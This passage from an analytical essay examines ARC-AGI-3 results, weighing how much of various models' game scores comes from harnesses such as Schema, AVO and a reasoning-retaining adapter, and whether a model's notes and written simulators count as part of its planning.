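*ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then ran the harnesses on the full public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. The results were close to all or nothing. In a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. In bp35, the model scored 0% with or without that harness.

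The foundation concludes that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. On this interpretation, the designers had supplied a strategy that happened to suit tr87, and Opus 4.6 had no strategy of its own for bp35.

The example supports a weaker conclusion than this. Neither tr87 nor bp35 is among the three games that the researchers worked with, so the harness helped in at least one game beyond them. Few of the people who tried bp35 in ARC Prize's own tests finished it, so Opus 4.6 might have failed there with any harness. The experiment shows that a score in one game is a poor guide to the score in another, and that an outsider can't easily tell how much of a harness's success comes from its designers.

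It is reassuring when a harness comes from a different field. NVIDIA (2026) developed its agent system AVO for jobs such as speeding up programs on graphics chips. The system gives a model long-term memory, tools and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA kept the same agent and changed only the tools and the evaluation. With Opus 5, AVO completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games and scored 100%. NVIDIA contrasts this with a baseline of 30%, which appears to be Opus 5's score on the hidden games. If so, some of the difference comes from the public games being easier.

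Nearly all the highest harness scores come from the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts these scores from developers and doesn't normally verify them. Competition entries are a better test of whether a harness works on new games, because they play games their designers have never seen.

ARC Prize awarded Tufa Labs the competition's first milestone prize, which covered entries up to the end of June. The Tufa Labs system had a small open model write and run Python code as it played. The team found that its hand-crafted tools made the model perform worse, and credited its progress to better models and to showing the model images of the game. The third-place team's best run had all of its system's extra machinery turned off. Both results suggest that detailed help from designers can hurt performance when the games change.

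According to Faisal, Tufa Labs had won the whole ARC-AGI-3 competition by December with a score of 72.6%. Its system had to run offline, so it couldn't use Astra or Fable. The system was still designed for ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation would count as preparation for this kind of game, but it could not have contained strategies for the particular games it played.

### How much credit goes to each

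OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces its headline figure of 99.9% at launch as a score for the model, but that figure depended on the harness. The same model scored 62.7% without its earlier reasoning, so The Next Web's title, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role.

The score rose 92 points from Sol in the Standard harness to Astra in the adapter. If we change the model first, the score rises 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%, and the adapter then adds 37. In this order, the change of harness accounts for 40% of the total rise.

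We could also change the harness first. ARC Prize's results don't include an adapter score for Sol on the hidden games. If retained reasoning and compaction had multiplied its score there by about 2.9, as they did on the public games, it would have scored roughly 22%. The harness would then have added 15 points and the better model 77, so the harness would account for only 16% of the same total rise.

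Neither order is correct. Memory helps a player more when it has something worth remembering, and good reasoning helps more when the player still has its conclusions at the next move. Asking how much of the credit belongs to the harness is therefore a little like asking how much of a field's area comes from its width. Researchers can still keep the harness the same and change the model, or the reverse, and in 2026 both comparisons produced large differences.

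### Paper, memory and the boundary of the planner

A person who does long division on paper is still the one doing the division. If a model's notes and stored reasoning are like that paper, they count as part of the planner, and the adapter score is the one to use. The Standard score is fairer if they are more like a clever assistant helping the player.

Retained reasoning has the strongest case for being counted as part of the planner. The people who set the human baseline had no external tools, but they remembered what they had been thinking before their last key press. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning. A harness that deletes this reasoning removes something the human players had and the model learned to rely on.

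The model's planning also has no natural boundary at the end of a move. A reasoning model writes its working a word at a time and rereads it as it goes. GPT-5's long plans for the Spanner problems depended on this. If we credit GPT-5 with those plans, we already treat text it wrote earlier as part of its thinking, and it's hard to see why that should change once the model presses a key.

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to know, including the address of a museum. He always carries the notebook and trusts what he has written in it, so it serves as his memory. A model's notes to itself fit this description well, since the model writes them and receives them as input again on every turn.

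Critics of Clark and Chalmers reply that consulting a notebook is different from remembering. This disagreement matters less for planning than it seems to, because a notebook stores a plan but doesn't work one out. Whoever chose the actions by considering their effects did the planning, wherever they kept the results.

When a model writes a simulator, it is harder to tell whether the model is planning, because a search program may choose the moves. GPT-4o couldn't solve Mystery Blocksworld problems by itself, but it could translate most of them well enough for an ordinary planning program to solve. It would be odd to say that GPT-4o planned in the second case. In DeepMind's code world models, too, the language model supplies the rules and a standard search method looks for the moves.

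The system as a whole does plan, because it uses the effects of actions to choose the ones that lead to a goal. A customer who only wants good plans has no reason to care which component found them. But the system's success isn't evidence that the language model can do means-end inference unaided.

The model deserves more credit for planning if it writes the search program as well as the simulator. A programmer who writes a Sudoku solver may never solve a puzzle by hand, but has understood how actions and goals connect well enough to express it in code. The model has shown a similar understanding, unless it reproduced a standard search routine from its training text.

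The software around a model varies in how much help it contains before the model sees a game's first screen. Retained reasoning adds no information about any game. A harness like Schema supplies a method of writing down the rules, testing them and planning with the result. The foundation's replay harness already contains the solution. Chollet can object to Schema's method as he does to built-in skill, because people supplied it and the model didn't have to acquire it.

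However, *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will move into the models themselves, as step-by-step reasoning did before OpenAI released o1. There are already signs of this. Astra invented a shorthand for its notes, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Opus 5 translating games into algebra and working out equations for reflections without being asked. On their own, both models did part of what Schema makes other models do.

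### The early failures under each answer

If written simulators and search count as part of the planner, the failures of early 2026 seem to be due mostly to inadequate tools. In tr87, Opus 4.6 went from zero to nearly full marks with the right harness, so it could already interpret the screen and carry out a winning strategy. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99% in Schema while OpenAI's best official score was still 7.8%. But this evidence comes from public games, and it can't show how much of the strategy the models would have found alone.

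Counting only retained reasoning changes the early results less. If OpenAI's two settings had tripled the best score in March, it would still have been only 1.5%. The settings might have helped those models more, since a model that never gets past the tutorial can't show how much it remembers. They might also have helped less, because remembering a false theory is of little use. GPT-5.5, for example, spent its moves in ls20 testing the theory that it was playing Breakout.

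The strictest definition of the planner includes only the model and the notes it chose to keep. Under this definition, the early scores reflect failures to learn and win new games, though not necessarily failures to plan. The models also get the most credit for their later improvement, from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November. They had only their own notes to rely on, so no simulator or search program supplied by a harness can explain that rise.
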